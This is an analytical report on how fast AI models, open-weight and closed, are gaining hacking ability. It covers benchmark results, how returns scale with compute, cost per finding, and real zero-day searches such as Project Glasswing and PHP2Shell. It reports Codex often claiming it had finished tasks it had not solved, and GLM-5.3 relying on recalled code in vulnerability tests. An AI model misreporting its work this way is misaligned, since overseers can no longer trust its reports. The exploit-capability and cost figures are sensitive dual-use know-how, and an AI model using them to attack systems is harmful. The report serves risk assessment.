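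The choice of benchmark can also make the lag disappear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, beating two of the best closed models then available. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) describes Anthropic's own run of ExploitBench, in which GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026 and GLM-5.3 from August, so the lag by that measure is about four months. Anthropic sells closed models and used the result to argue that open release is dangerous, which is a reason to repeat the test independently.

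Models may score well at finding vulnerabilities partly because they have memorized the code. The security company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model recalled from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot a planted change, but this is of little use for finding a zero-day that was in the original. Irregular saw closed models use recalled code too, so memorization probably inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is unclear.

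### What different hardware can run

A model has to fit in the memory of the machine that runs it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 1.51 terabytes at two bytes each. Users can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, a technique called quantisation, but this usually reduces its quality somewhat. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 still needs about 377 gigabytes, nearly twelve times the 32 gigabytes on a high-end consumer graphics card. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at the same precision needs about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on such a card.

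A data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold a quantised model of about 120 billion parameters. OpenAI released an open-weight model of that size, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Its ECI score of 140.8 is close to the 141.6 of o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model from January 2025, though the margin of error is several points either way. Newer models of the same size are likely to be better.

Running GLM-5.2 itself would take at least five 80-gigabyte cards for a heavily quantised copy and nineteen for the full-precision one, plus some memory for the text being processed. Rental prices vary by supplier and contract, but at an illustrative $3 per card per hour, an eight-card server would cost $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week. A small criminal group or most university departments could afford that.

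A hosted copy is much cheaper for light use. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2, almost all at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. They can charge so little because the model uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. The hardware must hold the whole model but does the arithmetic of a much smaller one, so a server that handles one user at a time sits mostly idle. Somebody running hundreds of agents at once, as a large search for software flaws would, can keep a private server busy and get similar savings.

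Models that run on consumer hardware lag further behind the best models than those that run on rented servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' general performance within a year. The hacking lags in the table come from much larger models, and a small model with the same general score may not hack equally well.

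### What small models can already do

Puri studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which fit on consumer machines. He used benchmark results for more than 5,000 open-weight models to calculate each model's average score on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model in the data scored 52%, so the trend describes fairly weak models. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

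He then estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, spear-phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim), voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. For each type, he took a real case, broke it into pieces of text, image and audio, and measured the work a graphics chip did to generate each piece. Because details such as message length were uncertain, he repeated the calculation over a range of values. Most of the estimates were within the capacity of a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer. Ten of the older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have provided more computing power than even the upper estimates.

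The calculation shows that attackers could afford the computing, but Puri concedes that small models may not yet be good enough for every campaign. He cites other experiments that suggest some are good enough. Models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and people identified deepfake images from a small model only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

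None of these campaigns involves searching for software flaws or copying a model to another machine. Once a deceptive message fools its reader, a better model adds little. Finding and exploiting flaws is more demanding. Even GLM-5.3, which is far too large for a home computer, completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios. Cheap consumer hardware is already enough for some kinds of AI-assisted fraud, but Puri's results can't be extended to zero-day discovery or self-replication.

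### General scores and withheld models

A model's general score can rise because it has improved at mathematics, even if its ability to hack stays the same. A dangerous ability can also jump while the general trend looks smooth. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched the models that came before those jumps, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. A lag of 4 to 7 months on those tasks is therefore no basis for predicting when an open-weight model might be able to copy itself.

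The measured lag also depends on when developers choose to release their models. Z.ai at first restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios, and a longer restriction would have lengthened the lag without changing what the company could build. Closed developers also withhold models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. If a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, an open-weight model that matches it in November appears to be four months behind, although the real gap is ten months.

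## Controlled tests of exploit discovery, and what a larger budget buys

Researchers usually measure hacking ability by giving an agent a task with a known answer. They can compare several models on the same task and budget to measure how much a better model helps, or vary one model's budget to measure how much extra compute helps. The second test is closer to the situation of someone who has downloaded a model and can rent more machines.

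### How researchers build and score the tests

Many tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a format that began as competitions for human hackers. The agent has to break into a program or website in an isolated environment to read a short piece of text, the flag. Cybench is a public set of 39 such challenges from four competitions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each agent a command line and Python, allowed it three guesses at the flag, and ran every challenge three times. An agent that finds the flaw but never reaches the flag scores zero.

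CyberGym uses real flaws from open-source projects written in C and C++. The agent receives an old version of a program that still contains the flaw and must construct an input that makes the program crash. Because the agent may trigger a different flaw instead, Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, also kept a stricter score, which counts a crash only if the same input leaves the repaired version running. The difficulty depends on how much the agent is told in advance. Some versions of CyberGym include a description of the flaw, while Lu and Chen supplied only the code, the point where input enters the program and brief notes on the input format. A crash is only part of an exploit, because an attacker who wants control of the machine must still work out how to use it.

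A cyber range tests a whole attack on a network of simulated machines. AISI's main range is The Last Ones, the corporate network on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with no passwords and has to steal some, move across four sections of the network and reach a protected database. It gets credit for each step, but a full attack requires all 32. If each step succeeded 95% of the time and the agent could never retry, it would complete the attack in only 19% of runs. Agents can retry by using more tokens, so a range also tests whether they notice their mistakes and recover from them.

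### Better models on the same tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner tasks. No model completed an expert-level CTF task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at such tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives slightly later expert-level results of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's own two results, so the order of the top two means little, but both lead the other models by a much wider margin.

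The models' results differed more clearly on The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of its ten runs in April, becoming the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, up from two earlier.

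Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finished 45% of the time would complete three or fewer of ten runs about one time in four, and six or more about as often, so the rise from three to six could be luck. A real improvement is more likely given the results on Cooling Tower, a harder range that simulates an organisation with industrial control equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and failed to complete the range. The newer version completed it in three of ten runs.

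AISI tracks how fast models are improving with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert would need. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

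Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the February trend, but the test had become too easy to show by how much. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI had also timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The direction of the trend seems secure, since two groups with different tasks found similar rates, but the exact horizon of the newest models is uncertain.

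Infosecurity Magazine reports a wider but less precise comparison by Forescout, a cybersecurity company that tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. A year earlier, 55% of the models it tried had failed basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed to develop an exploit. In 2026 every model completed the research tasks and half produced a working exploit on their own. Forescout benefits when customers worry about such attacks, and some of the rise could come from a change in which models it selected. But the result broadly agrees with the institute's, and its test covers weaker and cheaper models. Forescout named Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, as the most capable it tried. DeepSeek 3.2, also open-weight, completed the basic tasks for less than $0.70 in total.

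On Cybench, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt, Kassianik and colleagues measured scores of 94.1% for GPT-5.5, 86.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 86.3% for Kimi K3, 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.5% for GLM-5.2. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3, therefore beat Opus 4.8, one of the strongest closed models, at a price almost anyone could pay. The spending limit contributed to that result, because Opus 4.8 was still solving more challenges when it reached the limit.

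### More tokens for the same model

Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely helped an agent, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from an error. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports that models from November 2025 kept doing better as the budget rose towards the limits tested, while older ones gained less. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds in which the model acts and reads the result).

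The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If s₀ is the success rate at a starting budget T₀, and k is the gain from each doubling, then the rate at budget T is:

s(T) = s₀ + k × log₂(T / T₀)

The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Those figures imply a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. The first extra 2 million tokens would raise the rate from 5% to just over 10%, but after 50 million, the same gain would take another 50 million. The return on each extra dollar therefore falls sharply, even though the success rate climbs steadily on a logarithmic chart.

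*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's hacking results alongside tests in mathematics, medicine and software. Ten models attempted 71 CTF tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and five models attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million. The models were told when they had succeeded but received no hints. AISI's July 2026 summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that about 8% of the short CTF tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

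Longer tasks need more tokens even when everything goes well. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, and found that tokens rose with human working time as a power law, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, and its minimum works out at 1.5 million tokens for each of those hours. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round numbers rise faster than the measured exponent allows, so how many tokens a week-long attack would need remains very uncertain.

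This dependence on length changes what a rising curve means for an attacker. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the tokens an agent needs because a task is bigger from the extra tokens used to do better on the same task. A person hired for a longer job also costs more. If a ten-hour attack takes ten times as many tokens as a one-hour attack, the agent is equally economical on both. Returns worsen only when the agent uses more tokens for each hour of human work it replaces.

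The absolute costs are low in either case. At the 50-million-token limit, the institute's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Most of Irregular's cost up to $20, though some hard tasks approached $100. A full network attack costs more. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Mythos Preview is priced at five times as much as Opus. If discounts for repeated text were similar, a Mythos Preview run would cost about $425. A completed attack would then cost around $1,400 at April's success rate and $700 at May's, or $35 for each hour of expert work. This estimate is rough, but a small criminal group could afford even several times as much.

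A larger budget also makes recent progress look faster. In July, the best models had an 80% horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase for 20 times the budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days instead of 67 to 91.

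A doubling every 45 days would multiply the horizon more than 250 times in a year. A line through a few models is too little evidence to extrapolate that far, especially since the 14-hour horizon already exceeds the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours when the institute described it in May. The difference between the two budgets is better supported than either doubling time, so a test with a tight limit can miss an ability that anyone with more money could use.

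### One long run or many short ones

In the institute's illustration, a tester could use 50 million tokens for one long run with a 30% chance of success or for 25 short runs with a 5% chance each. If each short run independently had the same 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 72%. But if the model always solved a few easy tasks quickly and never solved the rest, 25 short runs would do no better than one.

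The tasks solved only after 10 million tokens suggest that long runs can reach targets that short ones miss. McFadyen and colleagues compared single long runs with several shorter attempts on several benchmarks. Splitting the budget into separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests, where each attempt starts with everything it needs. It helped least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps the results of its actions, such as files it has edited. Both hacking tests are in this second group, since an agent that has stolen a password would have to steal it again in a new run.

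Very long runs also waste money, because an agent can make a fatal mistake early and continue for hours. AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, including failed runs, at different limits. On difficult tasks, the cost fell at first as more runs had time to succeed, then rose as hopeless runs continued for longer. An attacker with many possible targets would do best to stop each run near the limit with the lowest cost per success and try another target, while a spy with one target has more reason to continue past that limit.

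### Where extra money helps and where it does not

*Beyond Success Rate* compares individual models under two spending limits. Kassianik and colleagues took finished runs with a limit of $2.10, then simulated a limit of $0.80 by counting a run as a failure if it had passed that amount before solving the task. The model and its actions stay the same, so only the limit changes. On Cybench, the larger budget raised the success rate of Opus 4.8 from 55.6% to 74.4%, DeepSeek V4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.3%, and GPT-5.5 from 91.5% to 94.0%.

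GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved most of the challenges cheaply. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a similar score by making more tool calls, about 145 per attempt against GPT-5.5's 21, and was still finding solutions after 800. Its tokens are so cheap that the two models cost nearly the same per success. On tasks like these, a buyer can make up for a weaker model by running it longer.

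DeepSeek V4 Flash's later successes were more expensive. Kassianik and colleagues report that all three rounds of the 39 challenges cost a total of $30.43 under the $0.80 limit and $48.88 under the $2.10 limit. That comes to about 34 cents for each successful run up to the lower limit and $1.53 for each additional success beyond it. The additional successes cost four to five times as much, but that price would hardly deter anyone with a valuable target.

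They ran the same kind of comparison on a defensive test, Boss of the SOC. This public exercise from Splunk, a company whose software searches security records, has 31 scored questions about two attacks on a fictional company. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. On Cybench, the extra money had paid for more commands and more chances to recover from a false start, but here it often paid for further searches after the agent had already missed the crucial record.

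More compute also helps defenders, so these results don't show that it favours attackers in general. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the defensive test when its limit rose from $0.80 to the full budget, more than it gained on Cybench. The test covers only one part of defence, investigating a break-in after it has happened. Defenders who search their own software for flaws do much the same work as attackers, so they should see similar returns on their spending.

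Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain in *AgentXploit*. They collected 72 known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source projects for building AI agents, and asked OpenAI's programming agent Codex to find and exploit each one without telling it what the vulnerability was. Its success rate rose from 38.4% to 45.8% when they raised the limit from 40,000 to 160,000 tokens, but part of the gain may have come from a change in instructions. With the lower limit, 92 of 216 runs ended with Codex saying it had finished when it hadn't succeeded, usually with tokens left. With the higher limit, Liang and colleagues told it to continue until it succeeded or ran out of tokens.

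| Test | Model or agent | Change in limit per attempt | Change in result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Best models | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 80% horizon from about 2 to 14 hours |
| Cybench (Kassianik and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.80 to $2.10 | 55.6% to 74.4% |
| Cybench (Kassianik and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 to $2.10 | 76.1% to 86.3% |
| Cybench (Kassianik and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | $0.80 to $2.10 | 91.5% to 94.0% |
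| Boss of the SOC (Kassianik and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 to $4.20 | 73.0% to 73.9% |
| Flaws in AI-agent software (Liang and colleagues) | Codex | 40,000 to 160,000 tokens | 38.4% to 45.8% |

The experiments cover very different ranges of budgets. The institute's largest budget for a short task was more than 300 times the larger of Codex's two budgets, so we can't tell from Codex's modest gain where Codex's limit lies.

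### The harness

Liang and colleagues also built a harness, AgentXploit, around the model that Codex used. One agent reads the code and records possible routes from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation. Another tries each route on a running copy of the program and revises its attack after every failure. AgentXploit succeeded 59.3% of the time. Codex reached 46.3% with a token limit equal to what AgentXploit used, though it didn't use all of its tokens. Dividing the work this way raised the success rate more than a fourfold budget did.

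Lu and Chen found an even larger difference. They ran DeepSeek V4-Pro in three harnesses on the same ten CyberGym tasks and counted any crash of the vulnerable program as a success.

| Harness | Tasks solved out of 10 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| The agent supplied with Cybench | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

The most expensive harness cost more than eleven times as much per success as the cheapest. If the price of running a model fell threefold a year, an attacker would have to wait over two years to save as much as by switching from the most expensive harness to the cheapest. Each harness attempted each task only once, so a repeat could easily give a different ratio. Lu and Chen give a plausible explanation for much of the gap, which is that the two weaker harnesses cut off the oldest part of the record when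 it grew too long, so the agent may have had to repeat work that was no longer in the record.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens needs a way to retain what it learned in the first million. In their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues replaced earlier parts of the record with a summary written by the model whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

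Lu and Chen also examined how agents used tokens in 200 runs, which covered four harnesses with and without add-ons meant to reduce token use. The average run used about 3.9 million tokens. Agents used 43% of them to find and understand the relevant code, and another 17% to work out what the flaw was and how to trigger it. The same two activities accounted for more than two-thirds of the obstacles in the 67 failed runs. Agents repeatedly fetched the same code but struggled to connect how a program handles input with the conditions that would make it crash.

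Better tools for this part of the work should let agents do more with each token, but such improvements have been hard to get. The four add-ons that Lu and Chen tested cut costs without lowering success rates in only 24.4% of comparisons. Their own tool, which keeps a lasting record of the evidence an agent has found, cut total cost on 20 tasks by 18.0% with Codex and 23.7% with OpenCode while maintaining success rates.

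Anthropic described a larger effect of this kind in June 2025. Models with no special training in cybersecurity succeeded in multi-stage attacks on networks with dozens of machines once researchers gave them a new toolkit. A harness is ordinary software, so anyone can copy a published one at almost no cost. It will usually be easier to obtain than a better model, and it improves every model its user already has.

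### What makes a curve flatten

Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent trying to break into a computer can see whether a program crashed or a password worked, so it knows when to try something else. AISI found that larger budgets didn't help on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Hacking gives an agent more frequent and more reliable feedback than medical advice does, which may be why hacking scores have risen so much with larger budgets.

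The model must also be able to use the feedback. In the institute's tests, newer models gained more from the same additional tokens, so training compute and inference compute reinforce each other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that, across AI tasks in general, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. The multiple is lower on easy tasks and higher on long, hard ones, which fits DeepSeek V4 Flash's success on Cybench and the weaker results of some open-weight models on The Last Ones.

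MIRI also found that performance plateaued at some number of tokens for models from every period it examined. This need not conflict with the hacking results, because Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most it received on The Last Ones, and may well plateau at a larger budget. For most tasks today, METR (2026) similarly expects an agent's score to flatten at a lower level of spending than a person's, but allows that this could change. Finding out whether ten times the money would help a particular model therefore requires testing it at that budget.

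A curve can also flatten because few or no tasks are left to solve. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on Cybench, and the newest models have solved almost all of the longest of the institute's short tasks. In such cases the plateau reflects the limits of the test, and the same spending might still produce gains on harder targets.

### Differences between the tests and real attacks

All of these tests use flaws that were already known. For an attacker, the closest equivalent is an n-day, because its public notice says what is wrong. When Liang and colleagues gave their exploiting agent a description of each flaw, it succeeded 88.0% of the time, compared with 59.3% when the system also had to find the flaw. In the run they examined, 20 of the 29 failures came from the search, because the system never found the right route.

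Real notices often give less detail than those descriptions did, but an attacker can also compare the program before and after the fix. *Measuring LLMs' Impact on N-day Exploits*, a June 2026 study from Anthropic, examined how far models can speed up and automate this work, because n-days cause a large share of real-world harm. The benchmark results suggest that cheap compute will help attackers with n-days sooner than with zero-days.

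Known flaws may also appear in a model's training data. Recall clearly helped on the defensive exercise, where GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points from the questions alone, without the security records. Recall seems to have mattered less in AgentXploit. After Liang and colleagues renamed the functions and variables, removed the comments and moved the files in 20 of their tasks, the share of attack routes their system found fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. A model could still remember the general pattern of a flaw after such changes.

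Stronger evidence comes from flaws that became public after a model's training ended. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could exploit smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended. The flaws the models found in these contracts were worth a combined $4.6 million. Memory of the attacks themselves is unlikely to explain these results.

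AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real network, taking more steps gives a security team more chances to notice an intruder. A budget of 100 million tokens might therefore help an attack much less in a defended network than in the simulation, or might even make it do worse than a shorter attack. Because of these limits, AISI claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it network access.

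Scores also depend on how often a model refuses the task. On Cybench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. Sol scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the account holder, though other conditions may also have changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused no attempts. A low score can therefore mean that the developer blocks the ability, which protects the public only while the block holds and no open-weight model can do the same work.

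Finally, researchers choose tasks that a machine can grade. A CTF always has a flag to find, and every CyberGym program can be made to crash. Somebody who searches a real product doesn't know whether a flaw exists, and may have to judge which of an agent's reports are true. Liang and colleagues checked all five reports their system made about one project, OpenHands. Two described valid flaws of the kind they were looking for, one described a different security problem, and two were false. Five reports are far too few to give a general error rate, but a benchmark score doesn't include the work of checking them.

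## Searches for unknown flaws in real software

Since 2024, companies and independent researchers have increasingly used AI systems to find unknown flaws in everyday software and get them fixed. Their accounts give a fair idea of how many real flaws AI systems can find, how much the compute costs, and how slowly the flaws are fixed.

### SQLite and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google built an agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws in source code. It found its first real-world zero-day in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. The flaw was in SQLite, a small database program inside most phones and web browsers, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had helped to locate another SQLite flaw. Google's analysts had already seen signs that attackers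 were preparing to use it.

A month later DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. DARPA had planted most of the flaws. It reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, and that they found 18 real flaws it had not planted.

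### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The number of flaws found jumped in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is strikingly capable at security tasks. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

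Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, describes searches by Anthropic and its partners. The partners searched their own products. Anthropic had chosen them because much of the internet and other essential infrastructure depends on those products. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet and many of its own systems. Its harness maps a project's code, starts separate agents to scan it, sorts their findings and writes reports. A second tool identifies the parts an attacker would probably target, so that the model can start there.

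In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the closest these accounts come to comparing two models on the same product. But Anthropic doesn't say how much compute or staff time went into each search, so part of the increase may come from a larger effort.

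In the open-source scan, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. To confirm a flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces it and reassesses its severity. Anthropic then checks that no fix already exists and writes to the software's maintainers. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

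Anthropic applies the second rate to all 6,202 reports and expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate holds only if the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones, and reviewers may have started with the most convincing reports. The rate also doesn't cover the other 16,800 or so reports, which the model had rated less serious. The model also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. According to the newsletter Natural 20, Anthropic said in April that expert contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, yet reviewers in May downgraded almost a third of the real flaws that it had rated high or critical.

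Some of the flaws Mythos Preview found were clearly important. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, and the model built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge a bank website's certificate. But outsiders can examine few of the others. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release, and he rejected the idea that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a flaw before it is patched would help attackers, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the totals until the patches arrive.

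### What a finding costs

Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) repeats Anthropic's figures for a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each on average. They produced dozens of findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network. If "dozens" means 40, the average cost per finding was less than $500, including failed runs.

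A later, cheaper search targeted FFmpeg, which browsers and streaming services use to process video. It has about 1.5 million lines of code, and people have spent two decades testing it with malformed files and reading the code by hand. Big Sleep had already found 13 flaws in it, and Mythos Preview had found more. The security company depthfirst had no access to Mythos Preview, so it ran its own agent on models it could get. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* reports that the agent found 21 further flaws for about $1,000. The agent had to produce an input that triggered each flaw, which removes most false reports before a person sees them.

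The company puts Anthropic's spending on FFmpeg at about $10,000. This allows a comparison of the two campaigns' total costs but not their cost per flaw, because depthfirst describes Anthropic's results only as "some security issues". Anthropic's cost per flaw would be $1,000 if it found ten and $250 if it found forty. depthfirst also sells its agent, which gives it a reason to publish a flattering ratio. Even so, the agent found 21 flaws that two of the best-funded AI companies had missed, which supports Schneier's doubt that finding such flaws requires Mythos Preview.

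Dividing $1,000 by 21 gives about $48 of compute per finding. This figure leaves out the salaries of the people who built the agent and the time they spent checking its output and writing to FFmpeg's developers. If an expert who charges $100 an hour spent four hours on each finding, the cost would rise to about $448. The figure also leaves out campaigns that fail. If depthfirst had also run four similar scans on other programs and found nothing, compute alone would have cost about $238 per finding.

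The type of flaw would also matter to an attacker. Several of the 21 let a malformed file or message crash the program or make it read memory that it shouldn't. One that depthfirst highlights could let a hostile video stream control what the program does next, but depthfirst's demonstration did not go as far as running an attacker's own code. Someone who wanted only that flaw would have paid the full $1,000 and still had to finish the exploit.

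The oldest of the 21 flaws had been in FFmpeg since 2003, but developers had introduced seven of them in 2023 or later. If a third of a new batch is that recent, FFmpeg doesn't fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model very well, because the model assumes a fixed stock of flaws that defenders can eventually exhaust.

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes a case from July in which one of its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and $25 to find a way to run code without a password on sites built with the WordPress software. (RCE stands for remote code execution.) CyberInsider names the researcher as Adam Kues and adds that he adapted instructions written for hard mathematical problems, which divided the work among several agents.

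The $500,000 and the $25 measure different things. A broker pays for an exploit that works reliably and that nobody else has, and the price is high because such exploits have been scarce. The $25 is the cost of one successful search, and researchers rarely report the searches that fail. If searches like this one often succeed, the broker's price should fall, and a drop in price would be better evidence of frequent success than any single find.

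### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released an urgent patch for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Researchers named the pair PHP2Shell. Both come from how PHP cleans up after a serious failure, such as running out of memory during a request. PHP can leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) gives the finders' own timelines. On 30 July, OpenAI invited the security company Calif to join Patch the Planet, which gives people looking for flaws in open-source software access to OpenAI's models. On 1 August, Ryan Austin of Calif found several possible lines of attack, and OpenAI credits the discovery to work with GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August and the second on 21 August. Wiz, a security company owned by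 Google Cloud, independently found the first flaw on 19 August and reported it five days later. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays WIRED's reporting, OpenAI also found the flaws independently, after Calif.

Two teams therefore found the same flaw within 18 days of each other, after it had been in PHP for more than a decade. In Ablon and Bogart's collection, outsiders found under 6% of the exploits in a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that good automated tools would overlap more than human experts do, and PHP2Shell fits that, but it is weak support. Both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A flaw that several teams find at once is also more likely to become famous, so one well-known case can't show how often this happens.

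Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying issue since 2024, but didn't regard it as urgent and disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, Calif's chief executive said that experts had noticed this class of bug decades earlier and dismissed it as too hard to exploit. Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one".

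If Tzadik is right, AI contributed more by making the weakness usable than by finding it. This matters beyond PHP, since many old projects have known bugs that nobody fixed because exploiting them looked like too much work, and cheap compute makes large amounts of work affordable.

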